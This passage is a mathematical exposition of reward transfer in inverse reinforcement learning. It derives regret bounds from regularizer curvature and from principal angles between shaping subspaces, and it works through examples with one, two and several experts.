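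The curvatures of h̄ and f* are inversely related. When h̄ curves more sharply, the penalty on changing behavior grows faster, so a given change in the reward moves the optimal policy less, and f* curves less. If h̄ curves only gently, even a small change in the reward can move the policy a long way. Bounds on the curvature of h̄ therefore give bounds on the curvature of f*, and hence on regret.

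### The two-sided bound

Let r and r' belong to a compact class R of rewards, and let d = ‖[r] − [r']‖ be their quotient distance modulo U_P. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that

(σ_R/2) d² ≤ SubOpt(r', RL(r)) ≤ d²/(2η).

The constant η measures the smallest curvature of h̄ over occupancy measures, and σ_R measures the smallest curvature of f* over the reward class, ignoring the directions in U_P.

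Swapping r and r' usually changes the regret but not either bound. In the two-state target environment, the agent with the negated reward has a regret of 0.48 under the true reward, while the agent with the true reward has a regret of 0.12 under the negated reward. Transfer arguments need the bounds in both directions, because the true and learned rewards swap roles between the source error and the transfer regret.

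The published proof of the upper bound cites a general theorem that the conjugate of a strongly convex function is smooth. Here is a direct argument. Strong convexity means that h̄ lies above each of its tangents by at least η/2 times the squared distance from the point of contact. So if μ = RL(r), moving to any other occupancy measure μ̄ lowers the score J(r, ·) by at least (η/2)‖μ̄ − μ‖². Changing the reward to r' adds ⟨r' − r, μ̄ − μ⟩ to the difference, and therefore

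J(r', μ̄) − J(r', μ) ≤ ⟨r' − r, μ̄ − μ⟩ − (η/2)‖μ̄ − μ‖².

Both occupancy measures satisfy the flow constraints, so μ̄ − μ is perpendicular to U_P. Only the part of r' − r that is perpendicular to U_P affects the inner product, and that part has length d. If x is the distance between μ̄ and μ, the right-hand side is at most dx − ηx²/2, which never exceeds d²/(2η). This holds for every μ̄, including the best one for r', so it bounds the regret.

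The bound depends on the square of d because the wrong reward shifts the agent's behavior by at most d/η, and correcting each unit of that shift gains at most d. The argument doesn't use steepness, so this upper bound also holds for strongly convex regularizers that rule out some actions.

For the lower bound, we have to show that an agent optimized for r really does lose something under r', and it is enough to find one occupancy measure that does better. Let w be the part of r' − r perpendicular to U_P, and try

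μ̄ = μ + αw

for a small α > 0. This shifts the agent's time toward state-action pairs where r' is higher than r, as far as the dynamics permit. Since w is perpendicular to U_P, the flow constraints still hold, and if α is small enough all entries stay positive.

The shift gains α⟨r' − r, w⟩ = αd² from the change in reward. It also has a cost, because μ was optimal for r. Suppose the gradient of h̄ is Lipschitz with constant L between μ and μ̄, which means that it changes by at most L times the distance moved. At an optimum inside M_P the score J(r, ·) has zero slope in every feasible direction, so it falls by at most (L/2)α²d². Altogether,

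SubOpt(r', μ) ≥ (α − Lα²/2) d²,

and we can set σ_R = 2α − Lα². The best choice is α = 1/L, which gives σ_R = 1/L, but this step may be so long that it leaves M_P or enters a region where L is larger.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour deal with this by adapting a 2008 theorem of Goebel and Rockafellar. They take the convex hull of all occupancy measures that are optimal for some reward in R, and enlarge it by a margin ε small enough that it stays away from the boundary of M_P. The constant L then has to hold only on this enlarged set. If D is the largest distance between two rewards in R, any α up to ε/D keeps the shifted point in the enlarged set. Setting α to the smaller of 1/L and ε/D makes σ_R at least α.

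### Why the lower constant depends on the problem

The gradient of a steep regularizer has no single Lipschitz constant that holds on all of M_P, although one would simplify the proof. M_P is bounded, so a Lipschitz gradient would also be bounded on it, but the gradient of a steep regularizer is unbounded there. For entropy, the curvature of τp log p is τ/p, which is 10τ at p = 0.1 and 1,000τ at p = 0.001.

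Two pairs of rewards can be the same distance apart and lead to very different regret. Consider one state, two actions and entropy regularization at τ = 1. If the actions are equally good under r and the second is better by 2 under r', the quotient distance is √2, and the agent that optimizes r has a regret of 0.43 under r'. If the second action is instead better by 10 under r and by 12 under r', the distance is still √2, but the regret is only 0.00005. In this case the agent chooses the second action more than 99.99% of the time under either reward, so changing the policy would gain very little.

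For a reward class that contains the second pair, σ_R is therefore at most about 0.00005. The upper bound does not have this problem. In this example η = 2, so the bound is 0.5 for both pairs, which is close to the true value for the first pair and almost 10,000 times too large for the second.

A single pair of constants has to cover the whole reward class, but the curvature that matters is the one between the two rewards in question. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a team that includes Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, avoid the loss by keeping the exact expression

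SubOpt(r', RL(r)) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) ⟨u, ∇²f*(r + tu) u⟩ dt, where u = r' − r.

This adds up the curvature of f* along the line from r to r', with more weight near r. In the one-state example, the curvature with respect to the reward gap is p(1 − p)/τ, where p is the probability of the better action. With τ = 1, it falls from 0.25 when the actions are equally good to about 0.00005 when their rewards differ by 10. The two-sided bound replaces the curvature with its smallest and largest values.

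Villin and colleagues study entropy-regularized tasks with a fixed number of steps N and no discounting. In these tasks, the curvature is 1/τ times the mean square of a sum of advantages. Each advantage is the amount by which an action changes the expected total of u compared with the policy's average. They show that if each state-action pair has its own reward parameter, the curvature in any direction of unit length is at most N²/τ. Regret over the whole task is then at most N²d²/(2τ). This bound does not get worse when some states are rarely visited, unlike the general formula for η in the 2024 paper.

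They also control how quickly the curvature can change between nearby rewards. In the same setting, if the distance d is below τ/(N(N + 1)), the regret is at most twice the value calculated using the curvature at the true reward throughout. For ten steps and τ = 1, this requires d to be below 0.009, so the estimate must already be very accurate for this local approximation to be reliable.

### A bound without curvature

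Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give an upper bound that holds for any regularizer, or none:

SubOpt(r', RL(r)) ≤ 2d.

To prove the bound, let r̃ be the reward equivalent to r whose largest entrywise difference from r', called δ, is as small as possible. The agent's behavior is optimal for r̃ as well as for r. Since the entries of an occupancy measure sum to 1, changing the reward from r̃ to r' changes the score of any policy by at most δ. The agent's score can therefore fall by at most δ, and the best available score can rise by at most δ, so the regret is at most 2δ, where δ is never larger than d. Without a strictly convex regularizer, r can have several optimal policies, and the bound holds for each of them.

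The following comparison of the two upper bounds does not appear in their paper. The quadratic bound is smaller when d²/(2η) < 2d, and dividing by d gives

d < 4η.

For larger errors the linear bound is better. We can always use whichever is smaller, as long as h̄ is strongly convex.

The threshold can be very low. For the two-state target environment, the general formula in the 2024 paper guarantees only that η is at least 0.0005, so the quadratic bound is better only for d below 0.002. The distance between the true reward and its negative is 1.51. At that distance, the quadratic bound is about 2,300, the linear bound is 3.0, and the sharper version with δ = 0.9 gives 1.8. The regret is 0.48. Much of the gap between the quadratic bound and the regret comes from the low guaranteed value of η, since this regret would be consistent with any η up to about 2.4.

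For very accurate rewards, the quadratic bound becomes the smaller one. Halving d halves the linear bound but divides the quadratic bound by four, so the quadratic bound guarantees that regret shrinks quickly as the learner collects more data.

### From source error to target regret

A transfer argument uses the lower bound in the source environment and the upper bound in the target. In the source, the expert's regret under the learned reward r̂ is at most ε̂, so the lower bound gives

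‖[r̂] − [r^E]‖ ≤ √(2ε̂/σ_R), with the distance taken modulo the source's shaping subspace.

This inequality guarantees that a reward is accurate if it fits the expert well. If σ_R = 0.01, for example, a source error of 0.0001 guarantees a distance of at most 0.14. Halving this bound requires a source error four times smaller. Without steepness, a reward can fit the expert well and still be inaccurate.

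In the target, the learned behavior is optimal for r̂, and we judge it by r^E. By the upper bound, its regret is at most d²/(2η), where d is now the distance modulo the target's shaping subspace. The constants can differ between environments, so σ_R has to be valid in the source and η has to be valid in the target.

If the dynamics do not change, the two distances are the same and we can combine the inequalities directly. The learned policy then has a regret of at most ε̂/(ησ_R) under the true reward. The linear bound gives 2√(2ε̂/σ_R), which is smaller unless ε̂ is below 8η²σ_R. Even in this case, a small source error can leave a weak guarantee when ησ_R is small.

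When the dynamics change, the demonstrations limit the distance between two rewards in the source, but the target regret depends on their distance in the target. The target distance can be large even when the source distance is zero, as it is for the negated reward. To complete the argument, we need to know how far apart two rewards can be in the target when they are close in the source, which depends on the angles between the two subspaces.

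## How far does a reward learned in one environment reach?

A learned reward r̂ that fits one expert well may still differ from the true reward r^E by a large element of the source's shaping subspace U_P⁰. In a target environment P, only differences that lie in U_P are harmless, so the loss there depends on how far U_P is tilted away from U_P⁰, as measured by the principal angles between them.

### Principal angles

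The covers of a partly open book lie in two planes that meet along the spine. These planes have two principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one plane and a direction in the other, which is zero because both planes contain the direction of the spine. The second is the angle between the directions perpendicular to the spine, one in each plane, which people usually call the angle between the planes.

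The general definition repeats the same step. For two subspaces V and W of dimension m,

cos θ_i = max ⟨v, w⟩,

where v and w are unit vectors in V and W, each perpendicular to the vectors already chosen from its own subspace. This gives m angles between 0° and 90°, in increasing order. The number of zero angles is the dimension of the intersection of V and W. The last angle, θ_max, is zero only if the subspaces are equal.

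Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define the principal angles θ_i(P, P') between two transition laws as the principal angles between their shaping subspaces, U_P and U_P', so there are |S| of them. The first is always zero because every shaping subspace contains the constant rewards.

To compute the angles, we find orthonormal bases for the column spaces of E − γP and E − γP', for example by QR factorization, and use them as the columns of matrices Q and Q'. The singular values of QᵀQ' are the cosines of the angles. *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026) describes the same method for arbitrary subspaces and notes that the result does not depend on the choice of bases.

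In the two-state example we can do this by hand. We list the state-action pairs in the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1). The source's shaping subspace consists of the state-only rewards, so an orthonormal basis is

½(1, 1, 1, 1) and ½(1, 1, −1, −1).

For the target, we can keep the first vector and take (−0.21, 0.86, −0.33, −0.33) as the second. The matrix QᵀQ' is then diagonal with entries 1 and 0.654, so the angles are 0° and about 49°.

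For larger problems, the `subspace_angles` function in the Python library SciPy accepts E − γP and E − γP' directly and returns the largest angle first. Code that computes the angles only from their cosines will be inaccurate for small angles, which are the important ones here. For example, double-precision arithmetic rounds the cosine of 10⁻⁸ radians to 1.

### From angles to reward distances

Write Π_V for the orthogonal projection onto V. The largest angle satisfies

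‖Π_W − Π_V‖ = sin θ_max(V, W),

an identity that *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also uses. The norm here is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. To see why the left-hand side is no larger than the right, take any vector x and write

Π_W x − Π_V x = Π_W(x − Π_V x) − (Π_V x − Π_W Π_V x).

The first term on the right lies in W and the second is perpendicular to W, so their squared lengths add. Because V and W have the same dimension, the first term is at most sin θ_max times as long as x − Π_V x, and the second is at most sin θ_max times as long as Π_V x. The squared lengths of x − Π_V x and Π_V x add up to that of x, so the sum of the two terms is at most sin θ_max times as long as x. The last principal vector in V attains this bound.

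For rewards, this means that if a change of length 1 is invisible in the source, removing the part that is harmless in the target leaves a remainder of length at most sin θ_max, and some such change attains this bound.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the identity to compare distances in two environments. For any rewards r and r',

distance modulo U_P ≤ distance modulo U_P⁰ + sin θ_max(P⁰, P) · ‖r − r'‖₂.

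The proof starts from the distance modulo U_P, which is the length of r − r' after projection onto the directions perpendicular to U_P. Replacing this projection with the one for U_P⁰ changes that length by at most sin θ_max · ‖r − r'‖₂.

In the two-state example, the true reward and its negative are 2.83 apart and have distance 0 modulo the source's subspace. Since sin 49.2° ≈ 0.757, the inequality bounds their distance in the target by 2.14, but the correct distance is 1.51. The gap comes from the constant part of the difference between the rewards, which both projections leave unchanged. The difference is 0 in state 0 and 2 in state 1, so its average is 1. Subtracting this average first leaves a difference of length 2, which gives the correct distance, 2 × 0.757 ≈ 1.51. We can therefore always remove constants before measuring ‖r − r'‖₂, which the published inequality does not do.

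### The single-expert bound

Let D again be the largest distance between two rewards in the class R. A source error of ε̂ limits the distance between r̂ and r^E modulo U_P⁰ to √(2ε̂/σ_R), so their distance modulo U_P is at most

D sin θ_max(P⁰, P) + √(2ε̂/σ_R).

Applying the upper half of the two-sided bound in the target gives

SubOpt_P(r^E, μ̂_P) ≤ (D sin θ_max(P⁰, P) + √(2ε̂/σ_R))² / (2η).

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state their theorem in a simpler form. Since (a + b)² is at most 4 max{a², b²}, the reward r̂ is ε_P-transferable to P with

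ε_P = (2/η) max{2ε̂/σ_R, D² sin² θ_max(P⁰, P)}.

The two forms agree when the two terms in the sum are equal, and the theorem's form is four times larger when one term is zero. For instance, if the target is the source itself, the sum gives ε̂/(ησ_R), as in the case of unchanged dynamics, while the theorem gives 4ε̂/(ησ_R).

The theorem complements the 2023 result of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour that one expert cannot guarantee exact transfer to a neighborhood of the source. Under the new bound, the loss in that neighborhood is small if the data are perfect and the angle is small.

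### What more data cannot remove

With more demonstrations the learner can make ε̂ smaller, and the term √(2ε̂/σ_R) shrinks. The other term stays. In the limit of perfect data, the bound on the regret is

D² sin² θ_max(P⁰, P) / (2η).

This remainder is a real bias, not just an artifact of the proof. Let u be the unit vector in U_P⁰ that is farthest from U_P. Suppose the reward class contains both r^E and r^E + ℓu for some length ℓ. Both rewards explain the source expert perfectly. In the target they are ℓ sin θ_max apart, so by the lower half of the two-sided bound, a learner that returns r^E + ℓu has a regret of at least (σ/2)ℓ² sin² θ_max, where σ is the target's value of σ_R. The worst-case bias therefore grows with the square of the sine. This argument does not settle the constants, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave the tightness of their bounds open.

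For a given source and target, the learner can lower the bias by considering fewer rewards. If it allows any reward between 0 and 1 on 144 state-action pairs, D is 12. If it requires the absolute values of the rewards to sum to at most 1, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do in their algorithm, D is 2 and the bias term is 36 times smaller. But the second class allows only much weaker incentives, so part of the improvement comes only from the smaller scale of the rewards.

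We can now ask how far the guarantee reaches. Suppose D = 2, the data are perfect, and we will accept a regret of 0.1 in normalized units. With η = 0.0005, the value guaranteed for the two-state target, the squared bound requires sin θ_max ≤ 0.005, an angle of about 0.3°. The bound without curvature does better here. It gives

SubOpt_P(r^E, μ̂_P) ≤ 2(D sin θ_max(P⁰, P) + √(2ε̂/σ_R)),

and so allows an angle of 1.4°.

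The regret can be far smaller than the bound. In the earlier two-state source, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75. Suppose the target differs only in that choosing action 0 in state 0 raises this probability to 0.85. The largest angle is then 3.8°. For the negated reward at τ = 1, the bound without curvature is 0.27 when we remove constants first, but the regret is only about 0.003. Although the agent optimizes the wrong reward, its actions have little effect on the next state in this target.

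### Bounding the angle by the change in dynamics

Angles are easy to compute but hard to picture. An engineer is more likely to know roughly how much the transition probabilities have changed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that

sin θ_max(P, P') ≤ γH_γ √(|S|/|A|) · ‖P − P'‖,

where ‖P − P'‖ is the spectral norm of the difference between the two transition matrices, each with one row per state-action pair.

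The idea is that nearby matrices have nearby column spaces, unless one of the matrices nearly flattens some direction. Let A = E − γP and B = E − γP', and take a unit vector Av in U_P. The vector Bv lies in U_P', so the distance from Av to U_P' is at most

‖Av − Bv‖₂ = γ‖(P − P')v‖₂ ≤ γ‖P − P'‖ · ‖v‖₂.

Since Av has length 1, ‖v‖₂ is at most 1/σ_min(A), where σ_min(A) is the smallest singular value of A, the least factor by which A stretches a vector. The largest such distance is sin θ_max, so it remains to show that σ_min(A) is not too small.

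Consider one action a at a time, with transition matrix P_a. The matrix I − γP_a has the same singular values as its transpose, which is easier to handle. Multiplying a vector x by P_aᵀ moves its entries between states and can cancel some of them, but cannot increase the sum of their absolute values, ‖x‖₁. Therefore

‖(I − γP_aᵀ)x‖₁ ≥ ‖x‖₁ − γ‖x‖₁ = (1 − γ)‖x‖₁.

For vectors with |S| entries, the Euclidean length is at least the sum of absolute values divided by √|S|, and at most that sum. So

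‖(I − γP_aᵀ)x‖₂ ≥ (1 − γ)‖x‖₂/√|S|.

The matrix E − γP stacks the matrices I − γP_a on top of each other, so for any vector v, the squared length of (E − γP)v is the sum of the squared lengths of (I − γP_a)v over the |A| actions. The smallest singular value of E − γP is therefore at least (1 − γ)√(|A|/|S|), and substituting this bound into the previous step gives the result.

For 36 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, we have γH_γ = 9 and √(36/4) = 3, so

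sin θ_max ≤ 27 · ‖P − P'‖.

A sine never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative once ‖P − P'‖ is above 1/27 ≈ 0.037. If only one of the 144 rows changes, by moving probability from one next state to another, the bound is uninformative once more than about 2.6 percentage points move. At γ = 0.99 the factor is 297 instead of 27, and this limit falls to about 0.24 percentage points.

Whether the bound is close to the truth depends on how long the effects of an action last. Consider two pairs of environments, both with two states, two actions and γ = 0.9. In the first source, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does, and the target adds 0.01 to this probability for action 0 in state 0. In the second source, the agent always stays where it is, and in the target, action 1 in state 0 moves it to state 1 with probability 0.01. Both changes have the same norm, and the bound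 on the sine is 0.127 in each case. The true values are very different:

| Source environment | Change in one row | Bound on sin θ_max | True sin θ_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next state is random | 0.01 | 0.127 | 0.0064 |
| Agent stays in its state | 0.01 | 0.127 | 0.061 |

In the random environment, the next step erases the effect of the change. In the other, an agent that moves to state 1 stays there, so the change matters over the whole effective horizon of 10 steps. The bound has to cover both cases, and in the second it is too large by only a factor of about two. When the transition matrices are available, it is better to compute the angle itself. (If they are estimates, the computed angles inherit some of their error.)

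### Different dynamics with the same shaping subspace

Close dynamics are sufficient for a small angle but not necessary. For example, in the pair of laws that failed the rank condition, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 in the source and 0.25 in the target, whatever the agent does. The norm ‖P − P'‖ is √2, so the bound on sin θ_max is 12.7. Yet the shaping subspaces coincide, so every principal angle is zero.

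The reason is more general than this example. Every row of P' equals the corresponding row of P plus the same vector Δ = (−0.5, 0.5), so for any function v of the state,

(E − γP')v = (E − γP)v − γ⟨Δ, v⟩ · 1,

where 1 is the constant reward 1. The last term is a constant, and constants belong to U_P, so the whole right-hand side does too. The two subspaces have the same dimension and are therefore equal, and every reward that fits the source expert exactly transfers perfectly.

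The argument works for any number of states and any vector Δ, provided that P' is still a valid transition law. A fault that sometimes sends a robot back to its charging station, and is equally likely after every action in every state, shifts all the rows toward the charging station. But it does not add exactly the same vector to each row, because it also scales down the other transitions. The two-state example has no other action effects to scale down.

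A norm is a poor guide to such cases. If all rows of P − P' have a fixed length, the spectral norm is largest when the rows are identical, which is the harmless case. More refined matrix inequalities help only partly. Xu (2018), in *On the perturbation of an L^2-orthogonal projection*, reviews one that replaces the product ‖A†‖ · ‖A − B‖ with ‖(A − B)A†‖, where the pseudoinverse A† recovers v from Av. For the 0.75 and 0.25 laws, this lowers the bound from 12.7 to 0.9, but the true value is 0.

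### When copying the expert would work too

Equal shaping subspaces also limit what the single-expert theorem can show about the value of learning a reward, because an agent that copied the expert would do as well as one that learned it. A policy π is optimal for r when r − ∇h̄ lies in the shaping subspace, and ∇h̄ depends only on π. So if U_P⁰ = U_P, the same policy is optimal in both environments.

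Something similar holds when the angle is small but not zero. Under entropy regularization, the reward τ log π^E has π^E as its optimal policy in every environment, so learning this reward amounts to copying the expert. If the reward class contains it, the theorem gives copying the same guarantee as any other reward with zero source error. To show that a learned reward transfers better than the copied policy, we would need to restrict the reward class or use more information than one expert provides.

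Experiments by Villin and colleagues are consistent with this analysis. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, and used principal angles to control how similar the environments were. When all the shaping subspaces coincided, imitation did about as well as reward learning. As the environments became more diverse, methods that used expert demonstrations from only one environment stopped improving with more demonstrations. For reward learning, they attribute this to a bias term like the one above.

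Another experiment tested the methods on 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. IRL from one environment did slightly worse than behavioral cloning, which fits a policy directly to the demonstrations. Its worst-case regret was 0.18, compared with 0.15 for behavioral cloning, when the training environments were about equally different from one another, and 0.24 compared with 0.20 when they were more unevenly spaced.

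## What does a second environment add?

With one expert, the recovered reward has a bias that more demonstrations cannot remove. A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics can remove it, because a wrong reward then has to fit the behavior in both environments. If the learner knows both policies exactly, the rank condition determines whether two experts are enough. With finite data, the learner can still recover a very bad reward even when the two experts satisfy the rank condition.

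Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this by adding a second expert to the two-state example. The first expert acts under the source dynamics P⁰, where the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. Under the second expert's dynamics P¹, this probability is 0.25, except that choosing action 0 in state 0 raises it to 0.25 + β, where β is between 0 and 0.75. As before, the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and the learner recovers its negative.

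If β = 0, the second expert has no influence on the next state either, and the negated reward fits both experts perfectly. For every β above 0, the rank condition holds, so a learner with perfect knowledge of both policies would reject the negated reward. When β = 0.1, action 1 in state 0 makes the rewarded state slightly more likely, so the second expert chooses it 52.4% of the time. Under the negated reward, the optimal share would be 47.6%. The experts' regrets under the negated reward are 0 and about 0.0013, so it looks like an excellent fit.

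In the earlier target, where the agent can stay in state 0 but can never leave state 1, the negated reward still leads to a regret of 0.48, several hundred times the regret of either expert. (With the target dynamics as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour print them, the discounted total would be about 1.1, not the 4.81 they report.)

More data would eventually expose the mistake. To separate 52.4% from 47.6% by three standard errors, the learner needs to see the second expert in state 0 about 1,000 times. For β = 0.01, the two shares are 50.2% and 49.8%, and the learner needs about 110,000 visits. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the second expert's regret under the negated reward is at most proportional to β. By the divergence formula for regret, the regret shrinks faster than that, roughly as 0.11β² for small β, because both policies differ from uniform by an amount proportional to β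 and the KL divergence between two nearby distributions is proportional to the square of their difference.

### The second principal angle

The rank condition only asks whether the two shaping subspaces share anything besides the constants. In the example they don't, but they almost coincide. The angle between them is easy to calculate. The shaping subspace of P⁰ consists of the state-only rewards. Write b = γβ, and list the state-action pairs in the order (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1). Up to constants, every shaping reward of P¹ is a multiple of

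(1 − b, 1, 0, 0).

After we subtract its average, this vector has length √(1 − b + 0.75b²). The part of it that is perpendicular to the state-only rewards is (−b/2, b/2, 0, 0), which has length b/√2. The sine of the angle is the ratio of the two lengths:

sin θ₂(P⁰, P¹) = (b/√2) / √(1 − b + 0.75b²).

This is the second principal angle, because the first belongs to the constants and is always zero. The following table gives the angle and the second expert's behavior for three values of β. The last column gives the factor that the angle contributes to the transfer bound below.

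| β | θ₂ | Expert's share of action 1 in state 0 | Share under the negated reward | Expert's regret under the negated reward | 1/sin²(θ₂/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37° | 50.2% | 49.8% | 0.00001 | 98,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.8° | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0.0013 | 900 |
| 0.75 | 35.8° | 71.4% | 23.3% | 0.18 | 10.6 |

At β = 0.75 the negated reward fits the second expert so badly that a few dozen observations would rule it out. The size of the change in the transition probabilities would not have predicted this. At β = 0.1 the spectral norm ‖P⁰ − P¹‖ is already 1.35, but most of that comes from a shift common to all rows, which does not change the shaping subspace.

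For two experts, the theorem of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replaces the rank condition with this angle. Suppose that θ₂(P⁰, P¹) > 0 and that each expert has a regret of at most ε̂ under the recovered reward r̂. Then r̂ is ε-transferable to the set of all transition laws, with

ε = ε̂ / [η σ_R sin²(θ₂(P⁰, P¹)/2)].

The constant σ_R must be valid in both source environments, and η must be valid in every target. Unlike the single-expert bound, this bound has no term that remains as ε̂ goes to zero. When ε̂ = 0, it gives exact transfer whenever θ₂ > 0, which is equivalent to the rank condition.

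With two environments, the second-smallest principal angle matters and should be large, whereas in the single-expert theorem the largest angle matters and should be small. These are the same angle when there are only two states. In a larger problem, the bound can be weak even if the two environments differ greatly in most directions, because a single direction in which their shaping subspaces almost agree is enough to make the second-smallest angle tiny.

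### Two crossing strips

The two-state example shows the geometry behind the theorem. If we treat rewards that differ by a constant as the same point, the rewards that fit the first expert perfectly form a line through the true reward r^E. The rewards that fit the second expert perfectly form another line through r^E, and the angle between the two lines is θ₂.

With imperfect data, each expert only tells the learner that r̂ is near the corresponding line. By the lower half of the two-sided bound, its distance from each line is at most

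ε̄ = √(2ε̂/σ_R).

In the plane that contains both lines, each expert therefore leaves a strip of possible rewards with half-width ε̄. Both conditions hold in the overlap of the strips, which is a rhombus centered on r^E. When the strips cross at a small angle, the rhombus is long and thin. Its far corners lie on the line that bisects the angle, and a point on that line at distance L from the center is L sin(θ₂/2) away from each of the original lines. The corners are thus at a distance of

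ε̄ / sin(θ₂/2).

This distance is 1.4 times ε̄ when the strips are perpendicular, 3.3 times when the angle between them is 35.8°, and 30 times when it is 3.8°. Regret in the target is at most proportional to the square of this distance, which is why the theorem contains the square of the sine.

Often it is known in advance that no two rewards in the class are more than D apart. The rhombus then gives a tighter bound on the reward error only if its farthest corners are less than D apart, which requires ε̄ < D sin(θ₂/2). With D = 2 and an angle of 3.8°, ε̄ must be below 0.067.

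### A short proof

The picture is only a guide in more than two dimensions, where the sets of possible rewards are no longer strips in a plane. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the general case by splitting the reward error into parts inside and outside each shaping subspace, then finding the largest error that satisfies all the constraints. The following proof, which is not from their paper, gives the same constant and extends more easily to several experts.

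Let x be the difference r̂ − r^E after we subtract its average, so that x is perpendicular to the constants. Let Q_k be the orthogonal projection onto the directions perpendicular to the shaping subspace of expert k. Then ‖Q_k x‖ is the quotient distance d_k between the two rewards in that expert's environment. Adding the squares gives

d₀² + d₁² = ⟨x, (Q₀ + Q₁)x⟩ ≥ λ‖x‖²,

where λ is the least eigenvalue of Q₀ + Q₁ on the rewards perpendicular to constants. If λ is large, no large error can be nearly invisible in both environments.

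It remains to show that λ = 1 − cos θ₂. Let W_k be the part of expert k's shaping subspace that is perpendicular to the constants, and let Π_k be the projection onto it. On the rewards we are considering, Q_k = I − Π_k. So λ is 2 minus the largest eigenvalue of Π₀ + Π₁. For a vector x of length 1, let p and q be the lengths of Π₀x and Π₁x, and let s = p² + q². Since s = ⟨x, Π₀x + Π₁x⟩, it is at most the length of Π₀x + Π₁x, and therefore

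s² ≤ p² + q² + 2⟨Π₀x, Π₁x⟩ ≤ s + 2pq cos θ₂ ≤ s(1 + cos θ₂).

The second inequality holds because the smallest angle between W₀ and W₁ is θ₂, and the third because 2pq ≤ p² + q². Dividing by s gives s ≤ 1 + cos θ₂. A vector halfway between the two closest directions of W₀ and W₁ attains this value, so the least eigenvalue of Q₀ + Q₁ is 1 − cos θ₂.

This is a known fact about pairs of subspaces. Reich and Zalas (2023) study algorithms that find a common point of two subspaces by projecting onto them repeatedly. In *Comparing the Methods of Alternating and Simultaneous Projections for Two Subspaces*, they show that each principal angle θ strictly between 0° and 90° contributes the eigenvalues ½ + ½cos θ and ½ − ½cos θ to the average of the two projections. The algorithms converge slowly when the smallest nonzero angle is small, which is also when two experts leave a large uncertainty about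 the reward.

Since 1 − cos θ₂ = 2 sin²(θ₂/2), we now have

‖x‖² ≤ (d₀² + d₁²) / (2 sin²(θ₂/2)).

If both distances are at most ε̄, the right-hand side is at most ε̄²/sin²(θ₂/2), as in the picture of the rhombus. In a target environment P, the quotient distance is at most ‖x‖, because every shaping subspace contains the constants. The upper half of the two-sided bound then shows that the regret is at most ‖x‖²/(2η), and substituting ε̄² = 2ε̂/σ_R gives the theorem.

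The bound on ‖x‖ in terms of the source distances cannot be improved without further information, because an error halfway between the two subspaces attains equality. When the two distances are unequal, keeping their sum gives a tighter bound than replacing both with the larger one. For the negated reward at β = 0.1, the distances are 0 and 0.133, and the true value of ‖x‖ is 2. The sum gives a bound of 2.8, while using the larger distance for both gives 4.0.

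The sum is also what the learner controls in practice. The algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour minimizes the sum of the experts' regrets, and their proof bounds this sum by ε̂, not just each regret separately. With that stronger guarantee, the bound for two experts is half as large:

ε = ε̂ / [2η σ_R sin²(θ₂/2)].

A factor of two is minor beside 1/(ησ_R), which can be enormous.

### More than two experts

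Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend their theorem to K experts by using only the pair with the largest second principal angle. They remark that the result may be loose, but it can fail completely even when the experts together determine the reward.

For example, suppose a robot has a dock and two rooms, and can choose "wait" or "go". From either room, both actions take it back to the dock. The robot is sometimes placed in a room at the start, so it visits every state. Three experts differ only in what happens when they choose "go" at the dock:

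- In the first environment, the robot stays at the dock.
- In the second, it moves to room 1.
- In the third, it moves to room 2.

No two of these experts identify the reward up to a constant. The first two reveal nothing about the reward for being in room 2, because neither can influence how often the robot is there. The first and third reveal nothing about room 1 for the same reason. The second and third can't distinguish the true reward from one that adds 1 in both rooms and subtracts γ for choosing "go" at the dock, since the penalty for going exactly cancels the discounted reward for arriving. Every pair therefore has θ₂ = 0, and the best-pair bound is infinite. All three experts together do identify the reward up to a constant, because the first reveals the reward for "go" when it leads nowhere, and the other two then reveal the reward for each room.

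The projection proof handles this case with almost no change. Let λ_K be the least eigenvalue of Q₀ + … + Q_{K−1} on the rewards perpendicular to constants. If each expert has a regret of at most ε̂, the squared distances add up to at most 2Kε̂/σ_R, and the same steps as before give

ε = K ε̂ / (η σ_R λ_K)

for every transition law. This K-expert bound, like the proof above, is not in the paper. For two experts it reduces to the original theorem. For K experts it is finite exactly when their shaping subspaces have only the constants in common. In the robot example with γ = 0.9, λ₃ is 0.081 and K/λ₃ is 37. The three experts are then as informative as two experts with a second principal angle of about 19°.

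Mathematicians have a name for the angle that replaces θ₂ here. *The rate of convergence in the method of alternating projections* (2010) defines the Friedrichs number c of several subspaces, which generalizes the cosine of the smallest nonzero angle between two. Choose one vector from each subspace, perpendicular to everything they all share. The number c is the largest possible value of the sum of inner products between different vectors, divided by K − 1 times the sum of their squared lengths. It is near 1 when all the subspaces almost share another direction. Reich and Zalas (2017), in *The Optimal Error Bound for the Method of Simultaneous Projections*, calculated the exact norm of an average of projections from c. If the experts' shaping subspaces share only the constants, their formula implies

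λ_K = (K − 1)(1 − c).

For two experts c = cos θ₂, and the result is again 1 − cos θ₂. For the robot, c is 0.96.

The K-expert bound can be worse than the bound from the best pair. Suppose we observe the two-state task under P⁰ and under both the β = 0.1 and β = 0.75 versions of P¹. The best pair, P⁰ and β = 0.75, gives a factor of 10.6. Adding the β = 0.1 expert raises the factor to K/λ₃ = 13.3, because that expert nearly duplicates the one under P⁰ but the bound still includes a separate error for it.

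We can fix this by weighting the experts. For any nonnegative weights w_k that sum to 1, the weighted average of the squared distances is still at most 2ε̂/σ_R. The bound becomes

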